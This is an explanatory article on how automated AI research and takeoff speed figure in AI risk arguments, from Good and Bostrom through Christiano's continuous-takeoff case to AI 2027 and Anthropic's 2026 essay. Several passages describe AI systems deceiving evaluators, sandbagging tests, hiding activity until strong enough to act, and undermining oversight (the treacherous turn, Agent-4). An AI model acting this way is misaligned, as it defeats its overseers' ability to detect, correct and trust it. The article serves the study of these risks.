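# Automated AI research and the return of rapid takeoff to AI risk arguments

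## What did the classical argument need a sudden jump for?

Automated AI research is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to build better AI systems, including writing the code, running the experiments and working out what to try next. It matters to debates about AI risk because it could create a feedback loop. If better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research yields better AI, progress could become very rapid once machines do most of the work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and writers on the subject have argued for decades about how long it would last.

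The oldest arguments for an AI catastrophe start from the loop. According to these arguments, a rapid rise to superintelligence, meaning ability far above the human level in nearly every field, would probably end in disaster unless somebody had first worked out how to control such a system. This classical argument developed over about fifty years, mainly in the work of the statistician I. J. Good, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

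### Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since machine design is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The argument leaves open how much each generation improves on the last and how long each one takes. There would be no explosion if, for example, the first redesign made a machine 10% better, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, because the total improvement would level off at about 21%.

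Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine, as Gizmodo recounts, so he did not mean the idea mainly as a warning. He did worry about control, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge later quoted the passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, along with Good's forecast that such a machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century.

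Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pictured the loop inside a single program. People have improved their tools and knowledge for millennia, but their brains, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking procedures would be improving the thing that does the improving. His blog post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) likened the difference to that between holding a fixed investment in a bond and using the returns to buy more bonds. He expected such a process either to peter out or to go "FOOM", his word for explosive self-improvement, because anything in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

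A commenter objected that the post's compound-growth equation allows any growth rate, so it doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. That seems right about the equation. Yudkowsky's reply to a similar complaint was a bet about timescales. He argued that a self-improving machine could move at an enormous range of speeds, and that people would find only a small part of that range comfortable.

Yudkowsky also listed ways in which ability might jump. A slowly improving AI might suddenly get ten thousand times as much computing power, by renting it or by taking over badly defended machines. Human brains do not differ much from chimpanzee brains in gross anatomy yet achieve vastly more, which he said "lightly suggests" a threshold somewhere in the design. He also expected a discontinuity, a jump in capability far above what earlier progress would suggest, once an AI could do AI theory the way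 human researchers do. This expectation is the closest precursor to today's arguments about automated research. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy magazine *Think*, adds another route, the computing overhang. If the software for general intelligence comes late, large amounts of cheap hardware will already exist to run it.

None of this amounted to a worked-out theory. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the argument in a long online debate in late 2008, later collected in a volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) still acknowledged, in the abstract included in MIRI's announcement, that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally.

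Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its fullest form. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of improving the system, and he expects design effort to surge once the system itself supplies most of it. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but he didn't rule out a slow one. If one project came out of the takeoff far enough ahead of the rest, it would have what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

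What happens next depends on the winning system's goals, and Bostrom relies on two theses about goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we cannot count on a superintelligence to care about people. Bostrom thinks it would be technically easier to build one that cares only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals give a system reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and removing threats. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi could use more computers, energy and matter, and people are both a possible obstacle and a source of material. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, said the danger came from a machine's indifference to people rather than malice.

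An obvious precaution is to test the system in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. In the best-known part of the book, Bostrom objects that a clever enough system with harmful goals has the same reason as a harmless one to behave well under test, because good behaviour gets it released. It might even fail some of the harder tests on purpose to avoid alarming anybody. Meanwhile, its developers would have years of experience in which more capable systems had proved safer, and would naturally conclude that the trend will continue. Bostrom calls the moment when that conclusion fails the treacherous turn, when a system that cooperated while it was weak becomes strong enough to strike without opposition mattering.

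The AI does not need to plan the turn in advance. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy. For a long time, the best way to do that is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then the AI becomes able to work out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the same goal more reliably.

### The argument in six premises

Put together, the classical argument runs as follows.

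1. Ability rises rapidly once AI can improve AI.
2. The rise continues until it reaches broadly superhuman ability.
3. One project gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. There is little warning, and no room for trial and error.
5. The system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it has reason to hide this.
6. The resulting loss of control is catastrophic and permanent.

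The numbered steps are this reference's own arrangement, not one used by Good, Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and the argument can be divided differently. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, maps the book chapter by chapter and derives the takeover from orthogonality, instrumental convergence, and the thesis that a superintelligence would have the means to bring the Earth's resources under its control. The speed of the takeoff hardly appears in Betz's map, where positive feedback supports only the claim that superintelligence is a serious possibility this century. The six premises here give speed more prominence because later writers came to dispute it.

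The premises are also not equally necessary. An AI attack that destroyed both civilisation and the attacking system would satisfy premise 6 without anyone ending up dominant. Premise 3 therefore describes only one way the catastrophe could happen.

### Which premises lean on a discontinuity

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) examined how much of Bostrom's case depends on a sudden jump. He wrote the analysis at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. He found that *Superintelligence* combines three features: misalignment as the source of the risk, a sharp discontinuity in capability, and the conclusion that existential catastrophe is a likely outcome. Adamczewski argued that the discontinuity is crucial to Bostrom's claims about decisive strategic advantage, the impossibility of trial and error, and the treacherous turn.

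A decisive strategic advantage (premise 3) requires the leading project to be far ahead of its rivals, who also have AI, and not just ahead of people. If every project improves gradually at the same pace, one that is some months ahead has only a slightly better system. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later made the case for continuous progress, estimated what a larger lead would bring in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group on the book. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. If it became ten thousand times more productive, it would command only a modest fraction of world output. Theft or conquest might close the gap, but he thought a world that had seen human-level AI coming was unlikely to be as unprepared as ours. In his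 view, the main question was whether capabilities could jump rapidly and unexpectedly.

Adamczewski treats premise 4 as a matter of degree. With continuous progress, AI stays near each level of ability long enough for people to use systems of that level, see small accidents and correct the faults behind them. A moderate discontinuity might bring accidents that kill thousands. He suggests that only a very strong one would produce a single moment at which AI causes an existential catastrophe with no lesser disaster beforehand. The classical argument therefore needed a sudden jump to rule out lesser disasters from which people could have learned. This reasoning assumes that people who see the accidents will agree on what they mean and find a remedy that works, and they might do neither.

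The treacherous turn depends on a sudden jump for a related reason. Deceiving people well takes skill, and if skills grow gradually, systems should at some stage try to deceive their developers and do it badly. Those failures would alert the developers to the problem. Bostrom's scenario therefore requires that the first system with a motive to deceive already be good at it, or at least that clumsy attempts go unnoticed.

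Premise 5 does not depend on a jump. Whether a system ends up with unintended goals depends on how its developers made it, and a system with such goals has a reason to conceal them whether progress is fast or slow. (A jump does affect the chance that the concealment works the first time.) So people could stop assuming a jump and still worry about misalignment. By 2019, Adamczewski reports, Christiano and Grace had done this, arguing that human values could lose their influence over the future even under gradual progress.

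### Three meanings of "sudden"

Adamczewski's finding is about discontinuity, but the older texts often describe takeoff only as "fast" or "sudden", which can mean three different things. Suppose one could measure AI ability on a single scale, the best system now scores 100 points, and progress has long been 10 points a year.

A jump in level means that the next system lands far above the trend. Suppose progress has been 10 points a year, and next month's model scores 200 instead of the expected 101 or so. Ten years of ordinary progress would have arrived at once, and nobody would have had a system at 130 or 160 to study. This would still be a jump in level even if progress then returned to its earlier rate.

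If the rate of progress rises instead, ability might grow by 10 points in the first year, 20 in the second, 40 in the third and 80 in the fourth, which brings it to 250. This gain would have taken fifteen years at the old pace. But ability still passes through every level on the way, and an observer who extrapolated from the recent acceleration rather than the old straight line would not be surprised.

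A takeoff's total duration depends on how far apart its start and end points are, so a takeoff can be short without a jump or any acceleration. If 100 points is roughly human and 105 is already far beyond human, the old steady pace covers the gap in six months. Yudkowsky had something like this in mind when he suggested that a village idiot and Einstein, who seem to us to stand at opposite ends of the scale, are close together on any scale that also has room for mice and chimpanzees. Acceleration also does not guarantee a short takeoff. If superintelligence lay at 10,000 points, reaching it would take almost ten years even if the rate of progress doubled every year. Bostrom's three classes of takeoff are based on duration, and *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the term, likewise describes a soft takeoff as lasting years or decades.

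Once the three senses are distinguished, some of the classical premises turn out to need less than a discontinuity. Bostrom's own example for premise 3 contains no jump. In it, a takeoff lasts one year, and the leading project is six months ahead of the next. A project takes nine months to reach the point where the system drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the point of self-driven improvement. Acceleration and a short takeoff are enough to make an ordinary lead possibly decisive. A six-month lead is ordinary by historical standards. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to the missile with several independently targeted warheads, Bostrom puts the gap between the first superpower and the second at one to sixty months.

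Premise 4 also doesn't need a sudden jump if the whole takeoff is shorter than the time people need to react. How short it would have to be is disputed. *The Problem*, a later restatement of the classical case, still relies on Good's feedback loop. One critic asked whether its conclusion would change if developers had three years to work with near-human systems before these became obviously superintelligent.

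The difference between a jump and an acceleration matters most for the treacherous turn. Suppose systems between 100 and 120 points are clever enough to try to deceive their developers but not clever enough to succeed. A jump from 100 to 200 skips that range. Steady progress at 10 points a year takes two years to cross it. At 80 points a year, such systems would still appear, but developers would have three months to catch one and decide what to do about it.

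## Why did many risk researchers stop relying on a sudden jump?

In the 2008 debate, Robin Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could transform the world quickly. In the volume that he and Yudkowsky later published, he guesses that the next great change in growth could make the world economy double in a week to a month, compared with about 25 years now. But he disputed that one small project could pull ahead of everybody else by improving itself in private. Over the next thirteen years, doubts of this kind grew into the case for continuous takeoff, in which AI may progress very fast but without a sudden jump.

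### Hanson's objection from economic growth

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. Its business plan is to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a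 few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the feedback loop between better tools and better toolmaking was too weak, because better software did not improve the team's brains.

Hanson later argued in *Foom Debate, Again* that dozens of factors have become more or less important to growth over the last few million years. He counts only three sudden and lasting increases in the growth rate, which came with humans, farming and industry. An AI's ability to alter its own design would be another new factor, and Hanson thinks it is unlikely to cause a fourth increase unless research on economic growth gives some reason to consider it special. He adds that each transition spread its gains more equally than the one before, which makes a single winner less likely next time.

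Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, as Hanson himself says. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of these debates, Hanson also expected human-like AI to arrive first as digital copies of human brains. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, so that expectation now looks wrong, but his point about the many small insights doesn't depend on it.

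### Christiano's slightly worse version

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) made the most influential case for gradual progress. It argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. It also argues that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, affecting economic growth and military power almost as much. If both claims hold, the incredibly intelligent AI arrives in a world that its predecessors have already changed, and its owner faces rivals who have those predecessors.

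Investors' incentives support the first step. If a project can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, Christiano argued, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth somebody's while to raise half as much for an AI that merely transformed the world, because the owner would collect six months of enormous profits. Similarly, somebody would have spent less money earlier on a large but not decisive military advantage, and could have used it to seize the later project's assets.

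People call this view "slow takeoff", which is a little misleading, because Christiano expected AI to have large effects earlier than his opponents did. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year.

Output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19% a year. Suppose it grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 35% in four successive years, then by 100% in the fifth. It rises by 113% over the first four years, so this takeoff is slow. If the first four figures are instead 3%, 3%, 5% and 10%, output has risen by only 23% when the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is fast. Both paths would be startling to live through, since the world economy now grows by about 3% a year.

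Christiano answered several of the arguments for a jump by pointing to the weaker systems that would come first. If a powerful AI could be put to use quickly while today's systems take a long time, systems in between would take an intermediate time. If a powerful AI would improve itself, a weaker one would do so earlier and more slowly. He also doubted that general intelligence depends on some missing "secret sauce", because past applications of AI had depended rather little on single insights. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the historical pattern, but thought the arguments for a jump in AI were nowhere near as strong as those for a jump in explosives. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

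### Chimpanzees and people

The opposing argument that Christiano rated highest comes from human evolution. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase changed little, while the second led to mathematics, nuclear weapons and spaceships. If AI follows the same course, a system slightly below human level will be like a chimpanzee and have almost no effect on the economy. The human and chimpanzee lines split about seven million years ago, which is a very short time in the history of animals. The same share of AI's history since 1955 would be about one year.

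Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for anything like scientific ability. A chimpanzee's success depends little on technology or on passing down knowledge, so there may be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at both but that natural selection did not favor. Culture also mainly benefits groups over generations, whereas natural selection favors traits with immediate benefits to individuals. A trait that has not been selected for can therefore improve abruptly once selection begins to favor it. AI developers want useful systems from the beginning, so they would make the simple changes early. Christiano therefore expected an AI at the chimpanzee stage to be nothing like a chimpanzee. He thought that such an AI, if it had existed in 2018, would almost certainly have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

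Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and found it plausible but far from fully convincing. First, Ngo saw only a 50% chance that simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture. Culture may not be very useful to an animal without human-like memory and social skills. A group that copies a skill correctly 95% of the time will, on average, pass it along a chain twice as long as a group that manages 90%, because it fails half as often. Small improvements in copying might therefore make culture suddenly much more useful, and a designer who had aimed at culture from the start would run into the same sudden increase.

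He then asked whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AI systems, and put the chance that they will at 30%. The field had dismissed neural networks, now the basis of nearly all advanced AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Ngo thought that modern methods make such oversights more likely. Developers set a training objective, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network in ways they do not understand well. If they train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that general ability follows, they may miss simple improvements, as happened in evolution. An insight that arrives late could also have a larger effect, because more compute will be available to exploit it.

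In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, objected that the important difference is what evolution and people select for, not how clever they are. Evolution was not selecting for culture, but people will select for usefulness. He compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly because of years of related practice. The student's algebra improves abruptly, but we can infer little from this about how someone who studies algebra from the start would improve.

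Shah's point weakens the chimpanzee case as evidence for a jump in AI. It gives less support to the idea that progress will be smooth, because usefulness might rise in steps even if designers aim for it directly. Ngo ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

### The search for past jumps

Researchers can avoid the dispute over apes by asking how often other technologies have jumped. Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts studied 38 trends in 21 areas of technology for *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept expanding until 2020. They began with about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many from members of the public (AI Impacts, 2019).

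For each trend, the researchers extrapolated the past rate of progress and measured how many years early each advance had come. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, or a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a discontinuity large if it equaled at least a century of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

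Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, and another 53 produced smaller or less clear ones. About a third of the trends (12 of 38) contained at least one large, robust discontinuity, but the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the figure for technology in general is probably lower. Neither of the AI trends had a jump of even ten years' worth of progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose without one from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, did not produce one either, although the researchers had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

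Grace (2020) described the ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is more instructive for AI. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but could not fly far enough to cross. When their range reached the necessary 1,600 miles or so, the record speed for crossing the ocean jumped to about four times that of the best passenger liners. Gradual progress in speed and range had produced a sudden jump in crossing speed, which was what travellers cared about.

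The results support Christiano's view that large jumps are unusual, though they also show that such jumps do happen. They give no reason to doubt that progress can accelerate. After the discovery of a new ceramic superconductor in 1987, for example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend on how much acceleration one already expected. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a steeper curve that also fits the earlier data.

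### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in an online chat, and the two then argued directly. They agreed that powerful systems will have weaker predecessors, but Yudkowsky denied that the predecessors must have nearly as much effect. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. He also thought that a small gain in skill could change an AI's behaviour completely. In his example, an AI that can conceal 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can conceal everything, and then act.

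On self-improvement, he answered with the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size, and the second has grown about 22,000-fold. By this analogy, mediocre self-improvement may well come before great self-improvement, as Christiano said, but perhaps only by a month or an hour. The example shows that a smooth change in design can produce an abrupt change in results, but not that AI research is close to such a threshold or would pass quickly through the stage of mediocre self-improvement.

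Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure. He argued that regulation and bureaucracy would keep even very useful AI from doubling the economy in four years, so output would stay on trend until AI abruptly killed everyone. The criticism is fair, because output depends on how fast people adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. A takeoff could therefore count as fast by Christiano's definition even if AI's abilities had improved without a jump.

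Christiano's case for smooth progress was partly economic. He put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions. He argued that one well-funded team could leap ahead at the board game Go, where few others had spent much, but would struggle to leap ahead of an industry that had spent trillions on research. He predicted that people would get poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and that these would speed up programming very significantly before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky did not think such precursors counted against his view, and the two had trouble finding near-term forecasts they disagreed on.

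### What was left of the six premises

By 2020 the philosopher William MacAskill was arguing that the newer case for AI risk had little in common with the older one except its conclusion. One reply that year held that researchers had become less confident of a jump without changing their basic assumptions. Those who expected a jump and those who doubted it both still believed that progress would be extremely fast once AI surpassed people at the relevant work. They disagreed about whether self-improvement would begin suddenly near the human level or weaker systems would already have been speeding up research for some time. If the technical problems are equally hard in both cases, the earlier acceleration brings human-level AI sooner, which makes the second possibility less reassuring.

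Continuous takeoff is therefore compatible with rapid improvement (premise 1) to a superhuman level (premise 2), and with misalignment (premise 5) and catastrophe (premise 6). But it weakens the premises of a decisive lead (premise 3) and a lack of warning (premise 4), the two that Adamczewski had found to depend on a jump.

Yudkowsky doubted that people would use any warning well. He cited the COVID-19 pandemic, in which rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they wanted. He expected that if operators noticed an AI avoiding behaviour they disliked, they would probably congratulate themselves on how good the AI was.

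Christiano conceded a great deal on premise 1. In the conversation with Yudkowsky, he described a point at which AI makes the whole field of AI research move twice as fast, after allowing for every human bottleneck. The next doubling of speed might take another six months, and the one after that three. If the pattern continued, research would reach four times its original speed after six months, eight times after nine and sixteen times after ten and a half, and could double any number of times more before the year ended. Some limit would presumably stop this, but the argument from slightly worse versions does not establish when. Christiano even thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

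## How did automated AI research enter the main risk arguments after 2023?

In 2021, Christiano's case for taking AI risk seriously did not depend on AI speeding up AI research. Over the next few years, other writers made that acceleration central to their arguments. Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff, built a quantitative model of it in 2023. Starting in June 2024, writers used it in a series of essays, forecasts and papers to argue that people might soon have very little time to deal with powerful AI.

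### A company staffed by copies

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, until the company fired him in April 2024. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, an article in The New Atlantis, he then launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, alongside *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series of essays. The fund gave him a reason to want investors to believe the essays' forecast, but anyone can check his arithmetic.

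Aschenbrenner opens the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* with a quotation from Good. Yudkowsky had described a single program improving itself, but Aschenbrenner pictured a company running millions of copies of a system that could do its researchers' jobs. Those researchers read the literature, come up with ideas, test them and interpret the results. They do all of this on computers, so he expected AI to take it over before anyone had automated laboratory biology or built good robots.

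Aschenbrenner estimated the size of the automated research workforce from prices. He assumed that by 2027 developers would have tens of millions of AI chips, each costing about a dollar an hour. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so thirty million chips could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that equals the output of about 170 million people. Aschenbrenner rounded this up to 200 million and set aside half the chips for experiments, which left the equivalent of 100 million human researchers working day and night.

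Aschenbrenner thought the automated researchers could probably make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Algorithmic efficiency had been improving a little over threefold a year, so each year developers needed only about a third as much compute to reach a given level of ability. Ten years at that rate would multiply efficiency by 100,000. He compared the gain to the one between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-4, or between a preschooler and a smart high-school student.

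Progress would therefore be about ten times as fast, even with roughly a million times as much research effort. He expected the speedup to be smaller than the increase in effort because researchers need compute for experiments, and the copies would have no more of it than the people they replaced. He thought they could still use it ten times as well by catching bugs in advance and running only the most informative experiments. Colleagues at AI companies told him that people could cut the compute used on most projects by a factor of three to ten in this way.

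James Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, objected that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning and contribute little to the best systems, apparently because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner answered that most of them had worked on other kinds of AI and did not know what the companies had learned in private. This may explain the academics' small contribution, but it is not evidence that more thinking can replace more experiments, so the tenfold figure remains a judgement.

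He did not expect an overnight intelligence explosion. He also sketched a slower path, on which AI systems with serious blind spots would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027. A year later, systems that automate more than 90% of the research would raise the factor to at least three, and the tenfold acceleration would come in 2028 or 2029. By Bostrom's definitions, a takeoff of about a year is moderate rather than fast.

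Even if research speeds up smoothly, the resulting systems might improve in jumps. Training a large model takes months, so Aschenbrenner suggested that a company might train only one or two during the explosion and put much accumulated progress into each. Suppose efficiency rises 100,000-fold in a year and the company trains a new model every six months. Each model would then incorporate a roughly 300-fold efficiency gain over the last, or five years of progress at the old rate. This would be the kind of jump the classical argument assumed, and it would result from the training schedule rather than a sudden insight.

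In a later chapter, *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner explains why this pace is dangerous. Developers in 2024 corrected their systems mainly by having people rate the systems' behaviour and reinforcing what the raters approved of. This method fails once the raters cannot tell good behaviour from bad, for instance when a system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. He thought researchers could find a replacement by trial and error if progress was gradual. But if systems went from roughly human to vastly superhuman in less than a year, the first notable safety failure might be a catastrophe.

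This restores the classical premise that people would have little warning and no room for trial and error (premise 4). But Aschenbrenner also wrote that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest AI risk. He was at least as worried about who would control it, because he expected it to give them a decisive military advantage and perhaps the means to overthrow the US government.

### A century of technology in ten years

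Five years after contrasting the newer case for AI risk with the older one, MacAskill published an argument that, like the older one, relies on very rapid progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that advanced AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. They expect this across technology in general, even if AI does not speed up its own development.

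The argument rests on the difference between two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The research effort that AI systems could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold and the compute available for running models was growing 2.5-fold. As long as AI contributes almost nothing to research, its growth rate hardly affects the total. But if people and AI systems each supply one unit of effort, a year later people supply 1.04 units and AI systems supply 25, so the total grows from 2 to about 26.

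MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the compute used for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about fivefold a year over the coming decade, down from tenfold or more in the recent past. They expect progress to be quickest in fields such as mathematics, where reasoning and simulation can accomplish a lot, and slower in drug development, where experiments take years. Thirteen times the research effort would produce less than a thirteenfold increase in discoveries. The claim that a century of progress could happen in a decade requires only a tenfold speed-up, but it still depends on how much research can proceed without slow experiments.

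They argue that this pace is dangerous because human decisions would not speed up with the technology. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a deadline of even 24 hours would have led to a much riskier choice.

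Besides takeover by misaligned AI, the paper covers takeover by the people who control AI, new weapons, and early decisions about the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the "all or nothing" view that everything depends on alignment. They argue that very fast progress could end badly even if every AI system did what its developers intended, so the lack of time is a problem whether or not the systems are misaligned (premise 5).

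### Four milestones in thirteen months

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors released *AI 2027* (2025), a story about the next few years in which an AI company automates its own research. They also published numerical forecasts to go with it. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume in *Takeoff Forecast* that training compute stays fixed and all progress comes from better software. This is a software intelligence explosion, a large acceleration of AI progress on roughly fixed hardware, which Eth and Davidson examined at length in a report that year. It could happen quickly because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

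The forecast assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and estimates how long the remaining steps would take.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed of software progress, compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone (median) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding of the best engineer, faster and in many copies | 5 times | 4 years, or none if the coder is already a superhuman researcher (15% chance) | March 2027 (assumption) |
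| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best AI researcher, faster and in many copies | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than any person | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than any person | 2,000 times | n/a | April 2028 |

A speed of 5 means a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five without AI. The authors estimate that a superhuman coder would make writing code about a hundred times faster. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because people would still have to choose the experiments and wait for them to finish.

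The medians add up to 118 years for people alone to get from the first milestone to the last, but the forecast is thirteen months because AI speeds up the research. For example, people would need nineteen years to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. The same work would take about nine months at 25 times normal speed and four weeks at 250 times. The forecast for this step is four months, since the speed rises from 25 to 250 times normal during it.

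These medians are highly uncertain. The forecast's 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work, and its interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The speeds in the table are best read as a worked example of how the loop could run.

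In the story, a misaligned system called Agent-4 quietly undermines the company's oversight while preparing to shape its successor, Agent-5. Bostrom's machine hid its goals until it was strong enough to strike, but Agent-4 can also act through the system it is building. The story's argument does not depend on correctly predicting what such a system would want. Lifland said in an interview (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any particular guess will probably be wrong.

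The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, moved the median date for the full automation of coding about three to five years later. The group had previously expected AI to speed up research more before it could do all the coding. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was already 2030 when the story came out. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later in 2026, the group judged that real progress was running at about 70 to 90% of the pace in the story.

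That is a good record for such a specific forecast, but it covers only the run-up to the first milestone and provides little evidence about research at 25 or 250 times normal speed. The forecasters have become more cautious about that later period. In simulations with the December model, the outcomes range from a takeoff lasting months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more compute is available. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year, and a 60% chance within three. The April forecast had put the median for roughly the same interval at about one year. In 2026 the group also began to account for the time needed to train each new model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

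### An AI company's version

By 2026, executives at AI companies were also making the argument. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that within a year or two a model might train its successor from start to finish, at least in a demonstration using models behind the state of the art. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he saw a more than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

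Marina Favaro and Clark made the fuller argument that June in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). They report that Claude writes most of the company's code and runs experiments well once someone has set the goal, but that people are still better at choosing which problems to work on. They argue that major new ideas come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI does nearly all of this work, each researcher can direct much more of it, and progress accelerates even if AI never learns to choose problems well.

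The reply makes some acceleration plausible, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would continue. People limit the pace as long as they have to choose the problems and check the results, and the authors say that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. They expect AI development to become substantially automated while people continue to set its direction. They also consider it plausible that AI systems will later build their own successors without people. The pace would then depend on compute and on how quickly the systems found better algorithms. Unlike Kokotajlo and Lifland, they don't give a numerical estimate of that pace.

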